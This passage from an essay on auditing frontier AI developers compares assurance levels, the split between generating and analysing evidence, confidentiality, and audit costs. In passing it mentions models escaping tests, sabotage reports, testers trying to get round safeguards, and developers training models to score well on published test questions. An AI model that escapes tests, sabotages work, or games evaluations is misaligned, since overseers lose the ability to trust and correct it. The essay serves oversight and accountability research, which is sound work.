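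| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of querying several versions of the model, with some private documents | Heavy: the auditor takes most statements at face value | "In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence of significant help." |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Moderate: the auditor assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it | "We repeated a sample of the company's weapons tests and got the same results." |
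| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Slight: the auditor assumes that its monitoring works | "No large model has escaped these tests." |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including hardware inspections and several independent teams | Almost none: the auditor plans for deliberate deception | "This holds even if the company tried to deceive us." |

In effect, audits at the lower levels mostly test a company's competence, while those at the higher levels also test its honesty. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but may miss those that take skill to draw out. Its evidence includes written representations, which financial auditors never treat as sufficient on their own. An AAL-2 audit should catch sloppy work and selective reporting of good results, but probably not a long-running fraud.

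Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible, but guessed that heavy investment might make them feasible in 2027. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they may gain from more auditing, but they openly state what each level would miss.

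The scheme improves on Burr and Leslie's rule in one respect, because readers can see how much trust a conclusion requires before deciding whether to accept it. But a single level for a whole audit can hide differences between claims. An auditor might rerun the weapons tests itself but accept the company's word about its training data. Readers would learn more if each important claim had its own level.

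### Producing facts and analysing evidence

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes outsiders who generate facts from those who analyse evidence, a distinction these rules mostly don't make. An evaluator who puts dangerous questions to a model generates facts, while METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports. Buck thinks the two jobs need different skills and finds it odd that people conflate them so often, citing *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example.

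For the weapons claim, for example, a virologist may be the right person to write and grade the questions. Deciding whether the results justify "no significant help" is a different task. It means asking whether a patient user could combine many harmless answers into something harmful, or whether the testers tried hard enough to get round the safeguards. More test results won't help much if nobody does this second task, and even a skilled analyst can't make up for questions the developer never asked. The EU Code provides for both tasks, since outside evaluators test the model and the AI Office reads the argument.

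Buck also asks whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. The omitted facts may be the company's secrets or the assessor's, and he classifies tests for dangerous abilities as concealing the assessor's. For tests about weapons, there is good reason to keep the questions secret, because publishing them could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to do well on them. But readers then have to trust the evaluator's choice of questions as well as its results.

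Assessors must also decide what to do when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues say assessors should draw an adverse inference if the refusal lacks an adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Buck sees a drawback in this. The AI Lab Watch project gave Google a poor rating for security because the company disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible for that reason. But if assessors give only their best guess, a company with bad news benefits from hiding it. An assessor could avoid choosing between these approaches by publishing its best estimate of the risk and a separate rating for access.

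### Trade secrets, security and cost

There is a strong case against disclosing evidence to the public. Publication can help competitors, as could have happened with the evidence Anthropic redacted, and a detailed report on weapons could show an attacker which questions get useful answers. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and add that most readers couldn't interpret them. The EU Code and SB 53 allow companies to remove sensitive material from what they publish.

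Auditors and regulators can read the evidence in confidence, though every additional reader could leak something. An auditor with several clients might also carry one company's ideas to another. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. METR's staff already use Anthropic's hardware, so some of these measures are clearly practical. Software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test is less proven. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

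Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at higher levels. A $1 million audit would equal California's maximum fine for one false statement, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The burden is heavier for small firms, and the EU Code lets them submit less detailed reports. A shortage of good auditors may be harder to fix than a lack of money.

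The benefit is much harder to estimate, but the possible losses are very large. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of damage. A $1 million audit would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an event by a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 1% to 0.9%. Nobody knows whether an audit would achieve that. The developer would usually pay for the audit, but most of the damage would fall on other people, so developers left to themselves will probably buy less auditing than the public would want.
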